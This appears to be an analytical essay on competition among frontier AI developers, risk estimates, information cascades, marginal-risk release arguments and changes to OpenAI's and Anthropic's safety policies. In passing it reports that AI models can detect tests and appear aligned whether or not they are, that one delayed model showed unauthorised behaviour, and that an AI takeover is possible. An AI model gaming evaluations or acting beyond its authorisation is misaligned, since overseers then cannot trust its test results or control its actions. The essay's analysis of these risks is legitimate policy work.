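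The effect is connected to the curse, though Tan's equations don't derive the connection. Two players can't each be safer than the other. If they are equally safe and each compares itself with its rival imperfectly, the one that most overrates its own safeguards will tend to deploy first. As in the curse, the most inflated estimate determines the outcome, but the players are estimating who should take the step, not whether anyone should, so Tan's other name for the effect, "benevolent preemption", describes it better.

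Rendall and colleagues use the term in a sense closer to the original. They write that even developers who try to act responsibly will probably disagree about what is safe, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome. But the least cautious developer could be one that underestimates the danger or one that knows the danger and wants to win anyway.

### What would make the developer stop?

An outsider who sees only that a developer took a harmful step can't tell whether the unilateralist's curse or a race led to it. A better test is to ask what would have stopped the developer.

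| What would stop the developer? | Likely cause | Remedies that fit | What won't be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing everyone's evidence | Unilateralist's curse | Pooling estimates, voting, a higher bar for acting alone | Good intentions |
| Compensation for holding back | Private gain | Liability, sharing the prize | More evidence of harm |
| A rule that also binds its rivals | Race | An agreement that everyone can check, regulation | One developer's restraint |
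| None of these | Different values, or very different starting beliefs | A collective decision about acceptable risk | Facts or money alone |

The same situation can be both a curse and a race. The two developers who stood to gain 15 would both accept a rule binding them both, because each prefers 0 to −2.5. Paying each developer more than 7.5 to hold back, or fining it more than 7.5 for acting, would also work, because holding back would then be better whatever the rival did. The fine would cost nothing if it deterred them both.

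Tan calculates how large such measures must be to close the suicide region and delay deployment until it benefits the two players together. Either a developer that deployed an unsafe AI would have to forfeit twice D, which is 40 in the example, or the loser would have to receive about 44% of the prize. Tan concedes that nobody could put up collateral worth twice a global catastrophe, but smaller amounts would still help. Sharing the prize also reduces the fear of coming second, while liability does not.

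Some remedies work on both the curse and the race. A penalty for acting raises the estimate a developer needs before going ahead, so it offsets some overestimates and some private gain, but it also deters some good steps. Armstrong points out that international institutions created to solve coordination problems also ease the curse, because countries share information and estimates of the benefits when they negotiate.

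### Private gain makes a smaller mistake sufficient

In the worked example of five developers and a step worth −1, a developer with a private gain of 0.5 will act whenever it estimates the step's value at above −0.5, even if it believes the step is somewhat harmful.

| Private gain | Chance that someone acts on its own estimate | Chance of action if all five use their average estimate |
|---|---|---|
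| 0 | 58% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 13% |
| 1 | 97% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 99.7% | 87% |

A developer that knew the true value would hold back if its gain were below 1, so sharing evidence still prevents most of the mistakes. If its gain were above 1, it would act anyway, and better evidence mostly confirms its decision. As the prize grows, the same five developers move from a curse to a race, even though they judge the step as well as before.

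A mistake can also start a race that nobody would otherwise want. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, the true hazard rate is 0.9, and both firms could sustain pacing if they knew it. But if one firm mistakenly believes the rate is 0.4, it expects to do better by racing, whatever its rival does, and its rival may then have to race too.

A developer may take a harmful step merely because it expects another developer to take it by mistake. Suppose that, in the earlier example of two developers who estimated −6 and +2, the first mover also gains 1 privately. The pessimist, whose estimate is more accurate, expects the optimist to go ahead and cause the harm anyway, so it might as well act first and collect the 1.

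### What the companies said in 2026

In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option to slow or pause frontier AI development. Its co-founder Jack Clark compared the situation to driving a car with a gas pedal and no brake (Quartz, 2026). Anthropic proposed a global agreement with a way to verify that competitors were complying, according to To Vima. The company thought a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less, according to a summary by Fudan University. Employees of several labs made the same point about competitive pressure in a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of each other (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*).

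These companies were saying they would slow down if their rivals had to as well, which is how developers in a race would answer the test. But a company can easily give that answer while no agreement exists, and it puts part of the blame on competitors. Companies' actions are better evidence. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause its own model training. The company didn't wait for its rivals to do the same, which suggests that alarming evidence can be enough to stop a developer, at least for a while.

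Not every company accepted that it needed others to slow down. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that some technology leaders bristled at the suggestion that they couldn't ensure safety on their own. If they are wrong, their mistake is the kind that produces the curse, and other developers' evidence might change their minds. In August, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described something closer to a race when he wrote of the need to "slow geopolitical rivals", in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. A rule that bound only American companies would not remove the motive to compete with those rivals.

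Benevolent preemption has been part of the industry's reasoning too. Tan says Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, have each justified moving quickly partly by the belief that their own company would handle AI more safely than its rivals. They can't all be right, and an independent comparison of their safeguards might weaken this motive in the companies that came out worse but strengthen it in the one that came out best.

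The companies' statements fit what Axios calls a classic prisoner's dilemma, but they also fit the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model, where both firms prefer pacing and race only because each expects the other to race. In that range, a reliable way to check on rivals might be enough to hold an agreement together. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company would gain by cheating even if its rivals complied, so an agreement would also need a penalty larger than that gain.

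## How far apart are developers' beliefs about catastrophe, and whose belief sets the pace?

Most leaders of frontier developers who have estimated the risk of catastrophe put it between 10% and 25%, but several refuse to give a number. If the least worried developer set the pace, Meta would probably be in front, because its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has publicly objected to talk of doom. But for much of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were in front, and their senior staff describe the danger as grave.

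### What people inside the companies have said

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), but he gave no probability. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. He personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* adds that Hubinger considered the risk from current models low. He worried instead about superintelligence emerging from AI systems that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who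 leads another research team at Anthropic, gave no number but wrote that the more senior AI developers' employees are, the more concerned they tend to be.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) puts his estimate of the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. Neither report gives a time frame, and things could go really badly without anyone going extinct.

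OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune (2023) reported. In September 2026 he told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters". Neither statement puts a number on the risk. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote the same month that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

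In a November talk, Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board in September, gave a "maybe 20 percent" chance that misaligned AI will disrupt people's normal lives within a year, because they are dead, enslaved or suffering collateral damage (quoted in Wilkins 2026, *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be “Dead or Enslaved”*). Christiano also said that building AI as quickly as possible would make an AI takeover something like a coin flip.

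Google DeepMind's leaders decline to give figures. Demis Hassabis, who ran the lab until August 2026, has called the risk "non-zero" and precise percentages "nonsense because no one knows" (TeamDay, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*). In July he recommended "cautious optimism" (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*). His colleague Lila Ibrahim told Royle (2026) that the chance of extinction was "not zero" and that anything beyond that would be a guess (*Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*).

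In a 2025 interview, Elon Musk, who controls SpaceXAI, put the chance of annihilation within five to ten years at "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent", according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*.

Zuckerberg is the outlier. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he is surprised that people developing AI talk so much about doom. His concerns include keeping human control of superintelligence, but he thinks the way to stay safe is to distribute it widely, so that people and institutions can check each other. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, is less relaxed and signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition (Fortune, 2026).

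All of these people work for American-owned companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai may be more or less worried than any of them, so the range of beliefs among all frontier developers could be wider.

### A 10% risk over what period?

AI researchers give lower numbers in surveys. In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked nearly 2,800 of them how likely human extinction or severe disempowerment was within a hundred years. *The Case FOR AI Existential Risk* reports a median answer of 5% and a mean of 14.4%, which implies that a minority gave very high figures. The same page reports that 89 superforecasters in a separate tournament estimated the chance of extinction at 0.38%.

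The period makes a large difference. If someone gives a probability p over t years, and the risk is the same every year, the chance per decade is

1 − (1 − p)^(10/t).

The table applies this formula to the developers' figures, the survey and an estimate Royle quotes from Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel-winning AI pioneer.

| Who | Outcome | Period | Chance given | Chance per decade at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
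| Christiano, 2026 | Misaligned AI leaves people dead, enslaved or unable to live normally | 1 year | About 20% | 89% |
| Musk, 2025 | AI annihilates humanity | 5 to 10 years | 10% to 20% | 10% to 36% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | Over 10% | Over 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | 30 years | 10% to 20% | 3% to 7% |
| AI researchers, 2023 (median) | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 100 years | 5% | 0.5% |
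| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None reported | 25% | Unknown |

On this measure, Hubinger's estimate is at least 20 times the typical researcher's, although the original figures differ only by a factor of two. Part of the larger gap may come from different expectations about timing. A researcher who expects superintelligence in 40 years could think it as dangerous as Hubinger does and still put almost none of the risk in the next ten years. The survey is also three years older than Hubinger's estimate, and AI improved greatly in between.

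Answers also depend on how the question is worded. In an earlier AI Impacts survey, from 2022, the typical answer was 5% for extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI in general, and 10% for such an outcome caused specifically by people losing control of AI. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) describes the 10% figure as close to Hubinger's. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome, so its probability can't be higher than the probability for AI in general. The higher answer to the narrower question suggests that many respondents had no settled estimate and were reacting to the scenario described.

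Some estimates are also conditional. *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, by an OpenAI researcher, argues that AI systems able to shape the world free of human control would "probably" destroy humanity. If "probably" means 70%, the overall risk is 14% when the chance of AI systems ever reaching that point is 20%, and 56% when that chance is 80%. Christiano's coin flip is conditional too, because it assumes the fastest and easiest route to powerful AI.

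More testing may not bring these beliefs together. According to the statement, models can often detect tests, so they will increasingly look aligned whether or not they are. Someone who accepts this will learn almost nothing from a good test result, while a more optimistic colleague will find the same result reassuring.

Musk, Hinton and Amodei gave similar figures for quite different questions. Careful calculations should produce different estimates for five years and for thirty, so "10% to 20%" seems more likely to be a conventional way of saying that something is unlikely but frighteningly possible. Hinton has admitted that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

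Critics have questioned estimates of P(doom), the industry's shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that people make up a number because the question is too complicated to think through. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that no data support the figures. That is fair, but it doesn't justify ignoring the risk. A company deciding whether to train a more powerful model still has to judge whether the danger is low enough, even if it doesn't write down a percentage.

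The figures also change as people repeat them. Shendruk turns Hubinger's decade into "by 2030", which cuts the period by more than half. Wilkins adds a deadline of about a year to Christiano's 50-50 estimate, although the quoted words don't include one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a 70% chance of a catastrophe in which AI takes control, and Hamamoto points out in a column for the company TIMEWELL that many people took this as a forecast of human extinction.

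### Could the warnings be strategic?

Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion when Hubinger made his estimate. Some people took his post as fear marketing, because saying that a product might end the world implies that it is powerful. Others suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI want regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (Lennard, 2026) argues that such talk draws attention away from data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

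The marketing theory fits Coxon badly. He left two months before any of his equity vested and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation (*Scoop*, 2026). This is good evidence that he is sincere, though not that he is right. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press and express more fear in private. Executives have reason to do this, because customers, investors and future employees may not want to hear that the company could kill them. If he is right, the public estimates understate how much these people fear a catastrophe.

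The investor Azeem Azhar, quoted by SiliconANGLE, argued that if Anthropic is honest, the risk of extinction should appear in the prospectus it files before selling shares. But companies list remote dangers there to protect themselves from lawsuits, so Anthropic would lose little by including extinction, and doing so would prove little, though leaving it out would be more revealing.

### The least worried developer is not in front

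If the simple model of the curse applies to training, the developer that worries least should have the most capable models.

That didn't happen in 2026. Meta joined the leading group later than Anthropic and OpenAI, and in July Musk conceded that Anthropic was "obviously currently the leader in AI", according to the Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk admits rival Anthropic is AI front-runner* (2026). His statement is fairly good evidence because he is a competitor. In October, Google took the lead, not Meta.

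This is a weak test because there are so few companies. If optimism were unrelated to who leads, the least worried of five developers would still be behind at least one of the others 80% of the time. The record is therefore evidence against the claim that the most optimistic developer always leads, but it doesn't rule out a moderate advantage for optimists.

It is still odd that people who worry about catastrophe are building the technology. Under the rule for acceptable risk, a 10% chance of disaster is worth taking only if disaster is less than nine times as bad as success is good. At a 25% chance, disaster must be less than three times as bad. Few people would rate the harm of human extinction that low, although differing values may partly explain why developers proceed.

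Part of the answer is that these estimates are about AI as a whole, while companies decide about one model at a time. Hubinger can put the chance of extinction above 10% and still call today's models low-risk. If a total risk of 25% came from 50 equally dangerous releases, each would carry a risk of about 0.6%. Each release would also bring only a fraction of the total benefit, so the trade would be no better, but a company would find it much easier to approve a risk of 0.6% than one of 25%.

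### Money and compute narrow the field

Most people can't train a frontier model, however optimistic they are. Anthropic was paying SpaceX roughly $1.25 billion a month, a rate of about $15 billion a year, for access to a data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, according to the Miami Herald. If money and chips decide who can lead, even the most reckless enthusiast may have no influence on the frontier, and the curse operates only among the few who can pay.

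Resources explain which developers are in the leading group better than they explain the order within it. SpaceX owned the chips that Anthropic was renting, but its own models were behind Anthropic's. Meta and Google also have enormous computing power, yet Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described Google in August as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. A better test of whether belief matters would compare developers with similar budgets to see if the more optimistic ones consistently trained larger models sooner.

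### Worried developers may think it better that they lead

Coxon's account of Anthropic fits benevolent preemption. He wrote that its staff understand the danger but are "locked in a race to get there first". Marks also cites fear of less responsible competitors, along with commercial pressure, as a reason companies keep building. Another reason, from Pachocki as quoted by Willison (2026), is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against rogue systems.

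Someone who reasons this way cares less about the size of the risk than about how much their own participation changes it. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 25% if a careful developer stays out. If it joins, everyone moves faster, and the risk becomes 27% if a rival leads but 22% if the careful developer does. Joining reduces the risk only if the careful developer has more than a 40% chance of leading. A company that overestimates its chance of leading may join when it should have stayed out.

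According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, no developer believes it can stop alone, because that "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it". If this is right, the least worried developer can set the pace without being in front, because the others work fast enough to stay ahead of it.

Outsiders can test this explanation, because a developer that races only to keep careless rivals from leading should slow down when those rivals fall far behind. The evidence so far is mixed. OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' break-ins, but Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than its best public one on 28 August. Neither company had a comfortable lead over the other, so this doesn't settle the matter. It would help if each company's leaders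 estimated the risk both if their company continues and if it stops. A leader who believes in staying ahead for safety's sake should give a clearly higher estimate for stopping.

### Do they act on what they say?

Musk's stated estimate puts him among the more worried leaders, but his company's record suggests less concern. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI policy adviser, told WIRED that xAI had the worst safety practices of the frontier developers "nearly across the board", and the AI Safety Index gave the company a failing grade. Musk was also raising billions for xAI in 2024 when he said there was a 10% to 20% chance of AI going bad (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Elon Musk says there's a 10% to 20% chance*). If conduct is a better guide to belief than interviews are, SpaceXAI may be the least worried developer instead of Meta. But neither company was in front, so the simple prediction that the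 least worried developer sets the pace fails whether we judge belief by interviews or by conduct.

Alex Bores, a New York legislator, made a similar charge. He accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite, and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills that would require outside audits. Lobbying is ambiguous evidence, since a company can oppose a bill because it is badly written. But if leaders routinely act as though the risk were much lower than they say, a ranking based on their public statements can't test the curse.

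Sacrifices would be better evidence of what developers believe. A developer that delays a profitable model, accepts an auditor with the power to stop a release, or moves much of its computing power to safety research gives up something that a company pretending to be worried would keep. OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in is some evidence of worry, although a company facing public anger might have paused even if it wasn't worried.

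### The optimists may matter more when weights are published

Training at the frontier costs billions of dollars, but a developer that already has a model can publish its weights almost for free. Optimism about the risk of catastrophe could therefore have a large effect on who makes a powerful model available to everyone, while having little effect on who builds the best one.

The leaders' disagreements fit this idea. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) contrasts Zuckerberg and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who fear that a few gatekeepers will control AI, with Amodei, who fears that dangerous capabilities will spread faster than anyone can contain them. Publishing weights is a precaution to people who share Zuckerberg's fear, but to Amodei it could be an irreversible mistake.

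Developers' behaviour is only a rough guide to their beliefs, though. OpenAI and Google signed Huang's July letter in support of open weights while selling closed models. Moonshot's willingness to publish Kimi K3 doesn't establish how dangerous its leaders think AI is. A developer that trails its competitors has a commercial reason to give its model away, since few customers would pay for the fourth-best one. If a developer that has always published its weights stops when it reaches the front, it probably published them for commercial reasons. If it continues even though it could now charge for access, its beliefs about the danger are the more likely explanation.

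## What changes once one developer has acted?

Once one developer has taken a risky step, its rivals have two new reasons to follow. The first developer's decision is some evidence that the step is worth taking. A rival's step may also add less harm than it would have before, because part of the harm is already done. Both reasons can be sound, but developers can easily give them too much weight. In most of the calculations so far, everyone decided at once, but real developers decide in turn and watch each other.

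### How sensible people copy a mistake

Careful people can follow each other into an error through an information cascade, in which later actors copy earlier ones and ignore their own evidence. The economist Abhijit Banerjee explained how this happens in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* in 1992, and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch did so independently that year in a paper on fads and customs.

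Suppose developers decide one after another whether to release a type of model, and half of these releases are good and half harmful. Each developer runs private tests that are correct 70% of the time. It can see what earlier developers chose, but not their test results. If the evidence is evenly balanced, it tosses a coin.

The first developer follows its own tests. The second also follows its tests if they agree with the first developer's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. If both release, the third can infer that the first developer's tests were favourable and that the second's probably were. Even if the third's own tests are unfavourable, the release is still 57% likely to be good, so it releases too. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have released whatever its tests found. The fourth and every later developer therefore copy the first two as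 well.

If the first two developers choose differently, their choices cancel out and the third starts afresh. With tests of accuracy p, the chance that the line eventually settles on the wrong choice is

(1 − p)(2 − p) / (2(1 − p + p²)),

which is about 25% when p is 70%. A single developer following its own tests would be wrong 30% of the time, so even an endless line of them does only slightly better. If 15 developers voted on the basis of their own tests, the majority would be wrong just 5% of the time.

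Developers who imitate the two choices that started a cascade add no evidence, even though a long line of them looks like overwhelming support. This makes a cascade easy to stop. If someone published one unfavourable test result as reliable as a developer's own, the next developer with an unfavourable verdict would hold back. It therefore helps much more for developers to publish their evidence than their decisions.

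Commercial pressure makes a rival's decision even less informative. If a developer always followed its tests, an observer who saw it release a model should become 70% confident that the release was good, up from 50%. If the developer wanted revenue and so also released half of the models that failed its tests, the observer's confidence should rise only to 57%.

### Releases are public, but refusals often aren't

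In the standard model of an information cascade, everyone sees every choice. AI developers see their rivals' releases, but they often don't see the steps their rivals decided not to take.

Suppose ten developers independently test a harmful step, each with 70% accuracy. On average, three release and seven hold back. An observer who sees only the three releases, and treats them as three favourable verdicts, should conclude that the step is 93% likely to be good. If the observer also knew about the seven refusals, that probability would fall to 3%.

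The next table applies this to developers who decide one after another. In one column every choice is public, and in the other refusals are secret and developers don't consider that others may have refused.

| Outcome | All choices public | Only releases public |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five developers takes a harmful step | 41% | 83% |
| At least one of ten takes it | 41% | 97% |
| Two or more of five take it | 28% | 69% |
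| All five pass up a good step | 20% | 0.2% |

Public refusals help because two early ones persuade everyone else to hold back, so the chance that someone takes a harmful step stops rising as the group grows. But two mistaken refusals can also stop everyone from taking a good step. When refusals are secret, the first release happens exactly as often as under the naive rule, and copying then makes further releases more likely. Copying matters most for steps that do additional harm each time someone takes them, such as dangerous training runs.

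Developers sometimes announce that they are holding back a model. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it was delaying a model called GPT-6.1 Astra (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. This explanation is more useful to rivals than the delay, because they can look for the same problem in their own models.

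Most refusals get no such announcement, but rivals can learn something from published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that nine of the twelve companies with such policies had set conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. These conditions show when a company intends to stop, but not how often it has done so.

### When is "it's already out there" a good argument?

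The other reason to follow is that the marginal risk, meaning the extra risk a release adds to what is already available, can be small. If one developer has published a dangerous training method in full, a second website with the same text gives an attacker almost nothing new. Withholding the second copy would protect hardly anyone and would make the text less convenient for honest readers to get.

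A follower can be right to take a step that the first mover was wrong to take. Suppose the first release of a kind of model brings benefits worth 4 and does harm worth 5, for a net value of −1. A rival's similar model might then add benefits worth 1, perhaps through lower prices, and harm worth only 0.5. The second release has a net value of 0.5, but the total is still −0.5, so it would have been better if neither developer had released anything.

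The argument assumes the new release is the same as the old one, but developers rarely release a model that isn't better in some way. A small gain in reliability can matter a lot in a long task. If an attack takes 20 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it succeeds 12% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time.

If a new model can do for $100 what used to cost $10,000, many more criminals can afford to try it, even though the most skilled could already do it. A model that runs on an ordinary laptop also reaches people who would never rent a server, and no server company can cut them off.

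Two equally capable models may have different safeguards. A closed model can refuse dangerous requests, and its developer can ban people who misuse it, but neither protection helps much once a rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The release makes dangerous abilities that already existed much easier to get at. The right baseline for judging the release is what a malicious person could actually do before it, which may be far less than the best existing model could do without its safeguards.

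A series of releases can also add up to a large risk when each developer compares its model only with the previous one. Suppose each new model raises the risk of some attack by 5%, and every developer considers any increase below 20% insubstantial. After four releases the risk has risen by 22%, and after ten by 63%, even though no developer has exceeded its own limit and each developer's figures may be accurate.

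A fixed baseline prevents this, and several companies use one for at least some of their thresholds. In passages METR quotes, OpenAI measures how much a model would help a novice create a biological or chemical threat compared with the tools available in 2021, and Google DeepMind measures one of its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction against a world without generative AI. Anthropic gives the best AI models of 2023 as an example baseline for judging whether a model could help create novel biological weapons.

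Fixed baselines have a drawback too. Once existing models exceed the limit, a developer that refuses to release an equally dangerous one gives up the benefits and prevents little harm. It makes sense to measure both the risk a new release adds, to judge whether that release matters, and the total risk, to judge whether the series of releases has gone too far.

### OpenAI tried to misuse its own model first

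OpenAI assessed both kinds of risk before it published the weights of its models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) describes the tests. Refusals offer little protection once the weights are public, so the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make them, a procedure they call malicious fine-tuning.

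They did this for biology and cybersecurity. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating a biological threat and trained the model on them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, while letting it browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. During these challenges, the model could write code and act on its own over many steps.

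The maliciously trained model did worse than OpenAI's o3, a closed model that was itself below the company's "High" threshold in both fields. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests of the larger model and agreed that its absolute risk had not reached the High level.

To assess the marginal risk, OpenAI also ran its biology tests on other developers' open-weight models. On most tests, at least one existing model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add marginally to the biological capabilities of open models but did not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release it.

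The researchers tested what an attacker could turn the model into, using one of the best training systems in the industry. They also checked the model against a threshold with a fixed baseline, so they did not depend entirely on other developers' judgment. This is a much better way to use the argument than only pointing to a rival's release.

Still, earlier releases by other developers made it easier to justify releasing gpt-oss, which the next developer could then include in its own comparisons. The wording "at or near" on "most" tests also leaves room for a small increase, and small increases add up over a series of releases.

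The bigger difficulty is that the tests are good evidence about what a skilled attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence about what someone could do with it several years later. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for severe risks, treats any one-off measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound, because people keep finding better ways to draw out those abilities. OpenAI can respond to such discoveries when a model is closed, but it can't do so for gpt-oss.

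### OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a rival does

OpenAI also added a marginal-risk clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Under the clause, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another frontier developer builds or releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable protection. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" this. It must then judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledge that it is lowering them, and keep them more protective than the other developer's.

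In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI writes that it "may adjust our requirements". The next sentence sets conditions that make the clause much narrower than that line suggests on its own. The clause drew criticism, and Fortune (2025) asked Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, for comment.

But the conditions are weaker than they look. If a rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective than the rival. The main limit is the requirement not to increase overall risk meaningfully, but that is a marginal judgment and has the problems described above. Several companies could each relax their safeguards by an amount that seemed too small to matter.

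A company also has to judge its rivals' safeguards from outside. If it has four careful rivals and an independent 10% chance of mistaking each one for a careless one, it has a 34% chance of making at least one mistake. This has the same structure as the unilateralist's curse, because one wrong estimate is enough to trigger the clause. The duty to confirm rigorously should reduce such mistakes, but a developer that keeps good safeguards secret will still look careless.

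Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models. Under the framework, the clause's conditions don't apply to this ordinary review.

In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, and kept the Preparedness Framework in use. By August it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), so the clause may change. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had found preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity.

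A company that has reserved the right to lower its safety standards when rivals do does not always use it. OpenAI has such a clause, but that summer it paused training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Constantin puts the overhead of its new monitoring at about 20% of computing power.

### Anthropic stopped promising to pause alone

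In 2025, Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026, it replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit on its own to following the industry-wide recommendations.

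Anthropic's reason for dropping its promise to pause is the fear that if one developer paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. It adds that the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME he doubted that it "made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

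Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on what competitors do. The first two rows of the table apply only to what Anthropic calls highly capable models. Under Anthropic's version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, these are models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that dramatically accelerate AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
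|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead, and no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| All competitors with such models, now or soon, have strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it can |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
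| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No specific promise to delay |

The last row describes the situation that originally worried Anthropic. A single careless competitor close behind releases Anthropic from both promises to delay, however careful the others are. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has "strong evidence" that all of its competitors are careful, so a rival that keeps its precautions secret could have the same effect as a careless one.

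Anthropic narrowed this gap in April. Version 3.1 added that the company might pause in other circumstances, and under version 3.4 it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. Anthropic would still decide whether to pause at the time, when the commercial cost of pausing would be highest.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use marginal-risk arguments without scrutiny. If the company relies partly on such an argument when the risk from the whole industry is high, it must publish how its safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, must approve the risk report along with the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when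 its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

Commentators disagreed about how much the old promise had been worth. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, but thought it better to break them openly than silently. GovAI also preferred honesty to promises that a company wouldn't keep, but worried that other developers would use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. An early proponent of such policies defends the new version in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, and denies that a substantial voluntary pause was ever a core goal. A reply to the post cites earlier wording about delaying "if needed", and argues that it would be odd to read this as "unless others are not also delaying".

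Anthropic's argument is strongest for training, where a developer that stops may lose its influence over how the technology develops. The argument is much weaker for publishing weights, since a developer can keep its weights private and still do research at the frontier. Anthropic also withdrew its promise because it expected a rival to act, whereas OpenAI's clause requires a rival to have acted first. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", and version 3.4 contains the same sentence.

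If every developer reasons this way, they end up in the avoidable race in Fudenberg and Koh's model. OpenAI described the same pressure in November, arguing that a developer holding back alone can lose ground and saying that its own pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Qi (2026) models two competing firms and finds that voluntary commitments can sustain a delay if each firm can see the other's commitment and detect a breach. Both companies publish their policies, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a developer has broken a promise to "strongly consider" pausing.

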